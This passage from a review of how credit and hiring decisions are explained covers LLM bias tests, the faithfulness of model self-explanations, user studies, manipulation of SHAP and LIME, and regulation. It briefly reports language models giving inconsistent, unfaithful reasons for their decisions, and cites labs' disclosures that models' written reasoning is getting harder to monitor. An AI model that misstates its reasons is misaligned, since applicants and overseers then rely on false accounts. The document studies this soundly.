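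Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small, and about a third of all the effects detected have confidence intervals that include zero. Rewriting the applications may also have changed more than the factor being tested. But a lender that cited the model's reasoning about debt in its notice would give the applicant a reason that the model had set aside for someone with the same debts.

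### The case for stated reasons

Models' explanations of themselves are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its other decisions. They gave 18 models short profiles of people and questions such as whether an employee was likely to leave. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person, with and without the explanation. The measure is

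gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent, for instance, the explanation has removed a fifth of the errors, a gain of 0.2. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer written by other, sometimes stronger, models, so they seem to contain some information that the other models lack.

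But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between four men and four women in the path of a car. It let the men die, citing a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the researchers swapped the genders.

This test also measures something weaker than faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani's imitation rules would have scored very well on it, even though they left out the factors a rejected person would want to challenge.

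Newer models may make the problem worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed signs that their latest models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

### Testing a language model from outside

Asking a language model what would have changed its decision is not a good substitute for testing the model. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research in which models could not reliably name the smallest change that would alter their own answers. Goethals and colleagues instead find the change by experiment. Their prompt counterfactuals adapt counterfactual explanations to systems that read and write free text.

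The main complication is that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Goethals and colleagues therefore run each prompt several times and compute a score, such as the proportion of outputs that have some property. They replace one word or sentence at a time with underscores, run the prompt again, and check whether the score falls below a threshold. If no single part is enough, they try combinations. The explanation is a set of parts whose removal brings the score below the threshold, where every part in the set is needed.

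In a simple example, Goethals and colleagues asked a model 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". On average, the stories were negative, but they were positive when the word "horrible" was removed from the prompt. The three main case studies concern political slant, toxic language and negative sentiment, and none involves a decision about a person. The researchers suggest using the method for decisions such as screening CVs, but they did not test this.

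A causal explanation can be correct but too odd to be of much use as a reason. Given a headline about a challenge to a debate, one model wrote right-leaning articles in 8 out of 10 runs. Hiding the word "to" reduced this to 1 in 10. That may be a true fact about the model, or partly luck with so few runs. The words that the method found did generalize somewhat. New headlines containing many of them produced right-leaning text 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines.

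For a loan application, the method would hide each sentence of the file in turn, then each pair of sentences. With 40 sentences and 10 runs per test, this takes 400 runs for the single sentences and another 7,800 for the pairs. The results would show which passages the refusal depended on. But hiding the applicant's income doesn't show what a higher income would have done, so the lender would have to substitute other figures to find out what would have been enough for approval. If the model refused almost everyone whatever the file contained, the method would not find any passage that the refusal depended on.

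The repeated runs may also show that a refusal was partly due to chance, which the lender would rather not explain. If the model refuses the same file in 8 runs out of 10, a faithful explanation of a refusal would have to include the small part that chance played.

### Who could use a mechanistic explanation

If an interpretable model is short and comes with the cut-off, an applicant can use it to check their own figures, redo the sum and object to a rule. Evidence from inside a neural network is of little direct use to them. They could understand a conclusion such as "the model inferred your ethnicity from your postcode", but they would have to trust whoever ran the experiment. Similarly, Goethals and colleagues say that methods for examining a model's internals require deep technical expertise and may not produce anything that the people concerned can interpret.

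An auditor with the right skills could use these methods to answer narrow questions. They are most useful when outside tests are ambiguous, as with the alumni groups, where changing the college also changes its prestige and location. They can also lead to a repair. But Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by changing names and counting interviews, which requires no access to the model's internals. Access is likely to be a serious obstacle because an employer that rents a commercial language model usually cannot inspect or edit its activations, so the auditor would need the developer's cooperation. Anyone who can submit applications can test the system from outside.

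A court would need an expert to explain which swaps the researchers tried, how often the prediction failed and which rival hypotheses they had ruled out. The court would also usually be deciding about one person, while the internal experiments mostly establish average effects. Running that person's file many times with only the name changed would give more direct evidence of a but-for cause.

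## What people understand from an explanation

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far on data rather than on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites surveys covering more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 7 percent of papers proposing such methods include any user evaluation.

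The studies that do involve people measure two different things. Participants' ratings of how clear, satisfying or fair an explanation was show how they feel about it. To find out whether participants understood it, researchers have to set a task with a right answer, such as predicting the system's next decision. The two measures often give different results. In the earlier work that Röber and colleagues review, people fairly consistently rate counterfactuals as useful and satisfying, but several studies found no improvement in what people could do with them.

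### Predicting the next decision

Röber and colleagues recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw SHAP values, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of one value. After 20 houses, participants guessed what the model would predict for 20 more, with feedback after each guess. No group that saw explanations guessed significantly better than the group that saw only predictions.

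Intervals did help with a different task. During the first 20 houses, participants estimated the real price while looking at the model's prediction, and the interval group's errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those of the group without explanations. Single counterfactuals reduced errors by about 0.12 standard deviations, which was not significant, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior seems too strong. The interval group may also just have relied more on the model, since in a later round, when participants could choose between the model's estimate and their own, they chose the model's more often than the group without explanations did.

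Some earlier comparisons were more favourable to explanations, but they didn't show that one type was clearly best either. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of them. In a study by Wang and colleagues, attributions and single counterfactuals were about equally effective at improving people's understanding of a model that predicted reoffending. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw how important each feature was could predict a model better but were worse at detecting its mistakes, which matters more to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

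A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, with 240 participants for each of three datasets, in which people studied an image classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Uninformative explanations during the study phase made their predictions worse.

### Ranges instead of single figures

An applicant who receives a single counterfactual learns the outcome for only one combination of figures. Suppose the Rule A lender says that it would have approved our applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10. A year later, the applicant has an income of 38 and savings of 12. They would now score 62, but they cannot tell this from the explanation. The lender could instead describe a region in which it would have approved every application, such as any income from 38 to 50 with any savings from 11 to 15.

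VanNostrand and colleagues compared the two forms using a model trained on a public loan dataset. They gave 252 American adults explanations of refused applications, as either points or regions, and asked each person 12 questions. The questions covered which change would most likely lead to approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which figure in an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People who saw regions answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, and those who saw points answered 5.46. The choice between points and regions accounted for 47 percent of the variation in scores, excluding variation due to how the researchers presented the explanation.

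Presentation made no detectable difference to the scores, but people worked faster with pictures, averaging 6.0 minutes compared with 8.2 minutes for sentences.

The participants' accounts help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the counterfactual, although a nearby application may still fail. Of the 127 who saw regions, 59 checked whether an application's figures fell within the ranges.

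But a region also contains more information than a point, and the questions tested that extra information. The researchers wrote the answer options by taking figures that satisfied the explanation and altering some of them. Someone with a region could often look up the answer, while someone with a point had to guess. The study is therefore better evidence that laypeople can use ranges than that ranges help them understand the model. This would also explain why intervals did not help Röber and colleagues' participants predict the model's output for new houses, though that task had ten features rather than four and did not involve a loan. Looking up the answer is still very useful for an applicant who only wants to know whether their new figures will be enough.

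VanNostrand and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they understood the system. Regions raised the average rating from 13.49 to 18.33 out of 25. People who rated their understanding higher tended to score better, but ratings and confidence together accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in scores, so many people must have misjudged how much they understood.

### Planning a second application

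Upadhyay and colleagues came closer to testing whether explanations help people reapply. They asked paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to act as career counsellors for students whom a model had rejected for internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course would add one star. The aim was to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent.

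The model had no information about the rent or the timetable. In some tasks, the explanation fit the timetable. In others, following it would have taken three semesters, although a different plan would have worked in two.

Three experiments, each with about 100 people, compared a ranked list of the three most important skills with another kind of explanation. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result for the other explanation first, then the result for the list. The number of semesters is an average over successful plans and can range from 2 to 3.

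| Compared with the list | Students accepted | Semesters, timetable suits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars showing each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than the list did. When the timetable conflicted, it delayed them by almost half a semester, a large effect (r = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). Most participants simply chose the courses in the counterfactual. With the list, they thought more about time, and many turned to the second skill if courses in the first came too late. The bars slightly increased the delay, apparently because some participants saw one long bar and concentrated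 on that skill.

Offering two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points (r = 0.51). When only one of them suited the timetable, participants usually found it and finished in 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with the list. When neither did, the delay was the longest in any of the experiments. These results support both Wachter and colleagues' suggestion of offering several counterfactuals and Barocas and colleagues' objection that the lender cannot know which ones suit the applicant's life.

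The list was less popular than each alternative, even though it led to faster plans than any of them when the timetable conflicted. A regulator that chose a format by asking people which they preferred could easily choose one that serves them worse.

These results do not apply directly to American adverse action notices. The list ranked skills by their weight in the model, whereas Regulation B's two methods rank factors by how far the applicant falls below an average. The bars also showed weights rather than Shapley values. Under Rule A, such a list would show our applicant that an extra thousand euros of savings counts for more than an extra thousand of income. That is more useful for planning than knowing which of the two is further below average, so the experiments are better evidence about disclosing part of the rule than about listing principal reasons.

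Choosing courses on a screen is also much easier than taking them. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima point out that research on recourse assumes people accept and act on the advice that requires the smallest change, and that nobody had verified this.

### Trust without comprehension

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that giving reasons makes a decision seem fairer, based on experiments with 4,250 people and three kinds of public decision. Binns and colleagues (2018) compared several styles of explanation. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, counterfactuals in that study led people to see decisions as more just, but the kind of decision mattered more than the explanation did. Both studies measured perceptions, which an agency can improve without making its decisions fairer or easier to understand.

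Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how well people resist accurate but irrelevant detail. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, and that everybody else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent, which is high but lower than the 94.8 percent it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

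The study's 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. All saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university behind it. Some also saw accuracy statistics, and a further group saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's figures and the exam results of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed the rule.

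People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the rule.

The groups were small, and their ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly. No participant saw a counterfactual or an accurate attribution, either of which could have exposed this rule by naming race and gender. The study does show the effect of padding, which a lender could add to any kind of explanation, even without meaning to deceive.

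### Noticing unfair decisions

Genuine attributions have not been a reliable remedy. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) found that feature-based explanations changed how fair people thought a system was, and that these perceptions were related to how often people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

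*Do explanations expose bias?* (2025) asked people to choose between a fair face-recognition model and a biased one using maps of the pixels that had influenced each model. They chose the fair model 52.8 percent of the time with one kind of bias, which is close to chance, and the biased model 58.1 percent of the time with another. People might do better with a credit notice, because a list of financial factors is easier to read than a map of pixels.

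A more basic difficulty is that a notice describes only one case, while detecting discrimination usually requires comparing cases. Almost anyone would object if a lender gave race as a reason, but if it gave a postcode, the applicant could recognise discrimination only by knowing who lives there and whether people from other areas with similar finances got loans. Karvonen and Marks had to compare many altered CVs to find bias in hiring models, and a rejected candidate can't make that comparison from a single letter.

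### Contrast, few causes and control

In a 2019 review of social science research, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. The psychologist Ruth Byrne wrote the same year that when people imagine a different outcome, they often change things within somebody's control. A counterfactual suits these habits, which probably explains much of its popularity. It contrasts refusal with approval, usually names only one or two changes, and can leave out anything the applicant cannot change.

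The same habits can mislead people. A short list can lead readers to assume that nothing else mattered. For example, some participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' study felt they had to follow one of two counterfactuals, even though neither suited the timetable and a faster plan existed. Xuan and colleagues' participants also drew conclusions that the explanations they received did not contain.

Contrastive explanations work poorly when the lender and the applicant have different comparisons in mind. An applicant may want to know why the lender refused them but approved a colleague on the same salary. A counterfactual compares the applicant with a slightly richer version of themselves, which may not answer that question. The preference for controllable causes can also make a refusal look like the applicant's own fault when part of the reason was their age.

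People also expect a system to reason roughly as they would. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the model required particular figures, especially when the advice was counterintuitive, such as to ask for a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender was predatory, although the advice was correct for that model. A faithful explanation of a strange rule may therefore convince people less than a false explanation that sounds sensible, as Lakkaraju and Bastani found with legal experts.

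### Volunteers and refused applicants

Most of the participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers judging invented cases, and they differ from refused applicants in ways that could affect the results in either direction. All but three of Röber and colleagues' participants had a university degree. VanNostrand and colleagues recruited only native English speakers with a record of reliable work on Prolific, trained them to read the explanations, and excluded those who failed basic checks. Most refused applicants get no training, but they have a stronger reason to read carefully than Upadhyay and colleagues' participants, who earned at most ten cents extra for a good plan.

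Failures in these experiments are therefore somewhat more informative than successes. If educated people who have just practised with an explanation still misread it, many applicants probably will too. A high score is weaker evidence that applicants would understand a letter they read at home, though the comparisons between formats may still hold.

None of these experiments followed people after a real refusal, so they cannot show whether recipients of adverse action notices correct more errors in their records, contest more decisions or succeed more often when they reapply. A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive different lawful notices, then counting disputes, corrections and later approvals. It would also need to record how long people took to get approved, because counterfactuals did worst on that measure in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments.

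The result would also depend on how the lender answers an applicant who calls with a question. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, that employees often do not know exactly how to handle the requests for explanations they receive. If our applicant asks whether savings of 8 would have been enough, somebody at the lender has to be able to enter that figure and tell them the result.

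## When the party that explains has an interest

A lender chooses how to compute the explanations it gives applicants, and applicants see only the result it chooses to send. A developer who runs SHAP on a new model wants to know what the model does, and will try other methods if the result looks odd. But when a lender runs the same software to explain a refusal, the applicant may use the answer to complain, sue or work out how the model works.

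In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the developer's situation cooperative and the lender's adversarial. They argue that a lender has an incentive to give whichever explanation is hardest to contest, and it can often do this without saying anything false.

The 24-year-old with an income of 50 and savings of 5 applied under the version of Rule A that deducts 10 points from anyone under 25. If one applicant in ten is under 25, and these younger applicants average 45 in income and 7 in savings, the 24-year-old's Shapley values depend on the reference group as follows.

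| Reference group | Income | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −2 | −8 | −9 |
| Applicants under 25 | +5 | −4 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. Age counts most in the first and not at all in the second. The lender could defend the second by saying that it compares like with like. The lender could also send a counterfactual about savings, which wouldn't mention age either.

### The argument against post-hoc explanations

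Bordt and colleagues start from the premise that an explanation must be true to help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. We can come to trust a human expert over time because an expert who misleads us loses that trust. But an applicant who is refused a loan usually gets one explanation and cannot test it, so the lender has little to lose by giving a misleading one.

Their next premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Explanation methods summarise different parts of the model's behaviour, such as how far an application is from the boundary between refusal and approval, how quickly the score changes when the application changes slightly, or how the application compares with others. Researchers can exclude methods that ignore the model altogether, but nothing in the model determines which of the remaining methods is right.

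The lender therefore chooses the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues illustrate these choices on public datasets. For one person in a set of census records, SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model for a typical applicant also worked on a second model of similar accuracy. In a set of medical records, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions but had different SHAP values for a patient whom they classified the same way. Most of these are single examples, so they show that the choices can matter but not how much they matter on average.

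An examiner has to be able to run the model to find out whether a lender's explanation has anything to do with it. But an examiner who can run it might as well test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings, and that a legislator who wants to leave companies no discretion would have to forbid opaque models.

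The premise about true reasons seems too strong. "You would have got the loan with savings of 10" is either true or false of the lender's model, and a Shapley value is exact once somebody has chosen which version to compute and which reference group to use. But there is no true answer to which of the hundred counterfactuals to send or which reference group to choose. Much of the ambiguity is therefore in the question, and the law can reduce it by requiring an answer to a more precise question.

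The last step also leaves out the applicant. An examiner's tests may show that a model treats women worse in general, but the applicant wants to know why their own application failed. And an authority that enforces a duty to state accurate reasons can't ignore the stated reasons, because it has to compare them with the model.

### How often methods disagree

The choice of method matters only if methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods put different inputs at the top, or gave the top inputs a different order or sign, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

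Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of inputs that two top-k lists share. If two notices list four reasons each and have three in common, their feature agreement is 0.75. Three stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs.

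Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how quickly the output changes with each input) to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and worst on news articles, but LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. They used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

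They then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. People often chose a method because its theory seemed better or more recent, its answer matched their intuition, or it was the usual one for data in tables. Fourteen said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of those, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used some measure of fidelity. If people who want the right answer choose this way, an authority will find it hard to prove that a lender chose wrongly.

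SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision each time it is run. The software usually compares an applicant with a random sample of the reference group, because using everyone takes too long. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it on the same model and the same person with different samples of 100. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top input differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0 percent. The problem was much smaller on the German credit data, where the usual top input came first in about 96 or 97 percent of runs.

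Another option is to replace the sample with a few typical cases. This made the results much more stable, but on the Give Me Some Credit data the top three inputs often differed from those found with the full reference data. A lender can therefore produce the same explanation every time and still be answering a different question from the one it claims to answer.

Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 people in this dataset once each, or roughly ten seconds per person. A lender could easily run SHAP several times and keep the list it likes best, though averaging the runs would be just as easy and more honest.

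Even agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence, because a developer can adjust how much the methods disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to reduce that disagreement.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose our lender finds that a rule approving everyone with an income of at least 50, whatever their savings, predicts repayment as well as Rule A. Our first applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, fails both rules. Savings of 10 would have been enough under Rule A, but no amount of savings would have helped under the income rule. Each explanation accurately describes its own rule, so the reasons the applicant is given depend on which rule the lender adopted.

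Real models behave similarly. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites studies in which equally good models often produced conflicting attributions, and in which counterfactuals from one model often failed on another. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining a model usually changed SHAP's results more than resampling did on small datasets, and less on large ones.

The problem is more serious when equally accurate models disagree about the decision itself. In 2022, Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability". *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains that someone refused by one model has grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved them. In that case the choice of model is a but-for cause of the refusal, although no attribution or counterfactual computed on the chosen model can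 include it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) adds that people whose outcomes change when the model changes slightly may also lack reliable explanations or recourse.

The lender can also choose whichever accurate model has the most convenient explanations, and those explanations may still be true of that model. But the same freedom would let it choose a less discriminatory model.

### Explanations that hide the reason

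So far the lender has only selected among true statements. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes this from changing the model or its data to influence the explanations. Researchers have shown that such changes can hide a great deal.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), race was the only important input to a model's decisions, but after the researchers' manipulation it disappeared from LIME's explanation and lost most of its weight in SHAP's. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed, on data about loans and violent crime, that manipulated models that would look fair to an auditor offered some groups recourse that was up to 20 times easier after a very slight change to their data.

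A company can also publish a misleading summary of its model without changing the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, used census incomes and criminal records to produce short lists of rules that closely matched an unfair model's outputs but treated groups much more equally than the model did. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that such summaries also held for people outside the data used to build them, so a company could keep using the same summary to defend later decisions.

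These are laboratory demonstrations, and none involves a real lender's notices. They show that a model can have problems its explanations don't reveal, but not that lenders manipulate explanations this way. A lender that wants to deceive applicants can more simply give them false reasons, as Citibank's employees did.

### What an outsider can detect

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the refused applicant to someone whom a bouncer turns away from a club because of their skin colour, while blaming their white shoes. The guest can check that their shoes are white and that they were refused entry, but not whether white shoes would keep anybody else out. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never show whether the bouncer is telling the truth, because some non-discriminatory rule always fits a single case.

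Two people may be able to test an explanation by comparing their outcomes. If one is turned away for wearing white shoes and the other gets in wearing them, the shoes weren't the full reason. For a lender, the equivalent is a pair of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as sex but get different decisions. Such pairs can be rare even when a model uses the characteristic. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and swapped details between real applicants. Swapping sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent of decisions. Swapping employment, age and foreign status as well changed 4.25 percent.

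They estimate that a tester would need 2,555 attempts in the first case and 160 in the second to be 99 percent confident of finding a pair. Calculating from the percentages alone gives somewhat lower figures, about 1,700 and 110. Either way, no applicant can send that many applications, and a lender could block anybody who tried. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, also consider such checks infeasible for individual customers, and object that the checks put the whole burden of proof on the customer.

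An authority that can run the model itself could easily make thousands of comparisons. It then has to check that this is the model the company uses for real decisions, because a company may behave differently during an audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes how an auditor can detect this with a second source of data that the company doesn't control, even an imperfect one. For a lender, that source could probably be the decisions that real applicants received.

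Selection among true counterfactuals is harder to detect. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. It tells a woman that it would have approved her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The model would also have approved her if she had been a man, a single change. Everything the lender told her was true, but by its own standard it should have told her about that change.

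Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch such a lender, using census data and a provider that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. In one test the auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds that make a random search repeatable. The provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes. Its answers for the first ten people fit that claim, and the auditor had to check 100 people to find eight who had a better counterfactual.

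Without the seeds, the auditor can't tell whether the provider selected a run or got it by chance. In 25 of 100 comparisons by Hinns and colleagues, runs that avoided the sensitive inputs produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average than runs that didn't. In those cases, the selective provider would have looked better than the honest one.

An auditor who reproduces every explanation exactly learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The lender may have tried other seeds or methods without disclosing them. It may also have chosen its standard after seeing the results, picking one that its preferred explanation would meet.

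### How far the remedies reach

The natural reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a method need not be immune to manipulation if someone other than the provider limits the choices. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare seeds in advance and that each sector have common standards for the method, the ranking of counterfactuals and the kind of model. An authority with access can then check whether the lender complied, and penalties give the lender a reason to comply.

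Yadav and colleagues propose using cryptography to do part of this. The lender first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a proof that the committed model produced the result and that the declared method produced the explanation. The random numbers depend on one value from the lender and one from the applicant, so the lender can't pick favorable ones on its own. For neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Each applicant could therefore verify something that now takes an authority to verify, without the lender revealing its trade secrets.

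But the proof covers only what the lender computed. The method is a version of LIME, which did little better than random inputs on complex models in FinRegLab's study, and running it correctly does not make it more informative. The lender also gets to choose the model before committing to it.

How well these remedies work depends on the kind of explanation. Attributions benefit most from fixed settings, because once a regulator has fixed the version of SHAP, the reference group and the number of runs, there is close to one right answer, which an authority with the model can recompute. In the example of the 24-year-old, requiring a comparison with all applicants would alone move age to the top of the list. But a lender that knows the method in advance can also prepare its model for it, as in the manipulation of LIME and SHAP. Regulators therefore also need direct tests that change age or race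 and run the model again, in a pattern the lender can't predict.

Penalties and access to the model deter lenders from reporting false counterfactuals, but lenders can still choose among the many true ones. Requiring them to report the one that ranks highest on a fixed ranking helps, because an auditor who finds a single better counterfactual has proof that the lender broke the rule. For a complex model, though, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the lender complied.

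Interpretable models leave the lender the least room to select an explanation. If the lender prints Rule A and its cut-off, one refused applicant with 60 points or more is enough to show that the lender doesn't always follow the rule. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this. Some caution is warranted because Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated their deception on decision trees, which are normally easy to read. Each person received a readable rule that fitted their own case but left out the real ground for refusal. This works only as long as people see different rules, so the lender should have to publish one rule for everyone.

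Publication doesn't limit which rule the lender adopts. The lender could still choose a rule that uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity over others that are equally accurate, though the use of postcode would at least be visible.

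## How a regulator could write the duty

A regulator that wants explanations it can check could name the method lenders must use, set tests that any explanation must pass, allow only interpretable models for some decisions, or require different explanations for different readers. It could also combine these designs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, discusses versions of all four. The paper does not represent the bank's views.

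### Naming the method

Regulation B's commentary comes close to this design for points systems. It describes two methods and requires any other method to give similar results. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested a similar approach for complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under this approach, supervisors could allow such a model only if the insurer also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The association acknowledges that these tools have limits.

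If a rule names the explanation method, companies know what to do and an authority can recompute the result. But a company can then comply by running the right software, even if the result is nearly worthless. A lender required to use LIME could send reasons little better than random ones, as in FinRegLab's study.

One of the association's examples shows how much a regulator leaves unspecified by naming only a method. An insurer tells a driver that driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. The driver can't tell whether their history raised or lowered the premium, or who the insurer compared them with. A regulator that named SHAP would also have to specify its settings and the wording of the explanation, then revise them as methods improve.

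### Setting tests

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that financial institutions set explainability standards for each use of a model, with stricter ones where more is at stake. They also suggest making developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones. Under this design, a false statement fails the test whichever software produced the explanation. Much of the burden falls on the authority, which must have access to models and employ staff who can run them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training those staff will be hard.

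The design fails if companies write the tests themselves, because they can choose standards that their explanations already meet. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. But a regulator doesn't need such a measure for every statement, since anyone with access to the lender's system can check whether a stated change would have led to approval.

### Requiring interpretable models

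Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that legislators who want transparency should look to interpretable models. They accept that these models may sometimes be less accurate, but would rather face that trade-off openly than rely on post-hoc explanations. The insurance supervisors' association also suggests simpler models where the risk is high or the explanation tools are weak.

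The advantage of requiring an interpretable model is that the rule is its own explanation. The loss of accuracy seems small for ordinary credit data, but the requirement would be hard to apply to systems that read CVs or letters. A regulator would also have to define "interpretable", or a lender could claim the label for an additive model with several hundred curves. One testable definition is that an ordinary person can reproduce the result using the notice and a calculator. Even then, the lender could adopt a readable rule that it has no good reason to use.

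Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest an exception in the other direction, which would let supervisors allow a complex model that falls slightly short of the standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. This makes sense for a model that helps a bank manage its own risks, but less sense for refusals, because the bank gets most of the benefit of the accuracy while the applicant loses the explanation. Few credit models would qualify if supervisors applied the performance condition strictly.

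### Different explanations for different readers

The insurance supervisors' association would have auditors and supervisors receive more technical detail than policyholders. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences. The model risk management guidelines they reviewed mainly concern the institution's own understanding, so a bank could satisfy its supervisor and still tell a rejected applicant very little.

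A human reviewer needs different information. Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. It recommends that systems show staff how uncertain the output is.

The table shows which kind of explanation suits which purpose.

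| Purpose | Counterfactual | Feature attribution | Causal model of the applicant's circumstances | The rule or internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Can show whether the error decided the outcome | Shows how much the wrong figure counted | Little use | Lets the applicant redo the sum, if the rule is simple |
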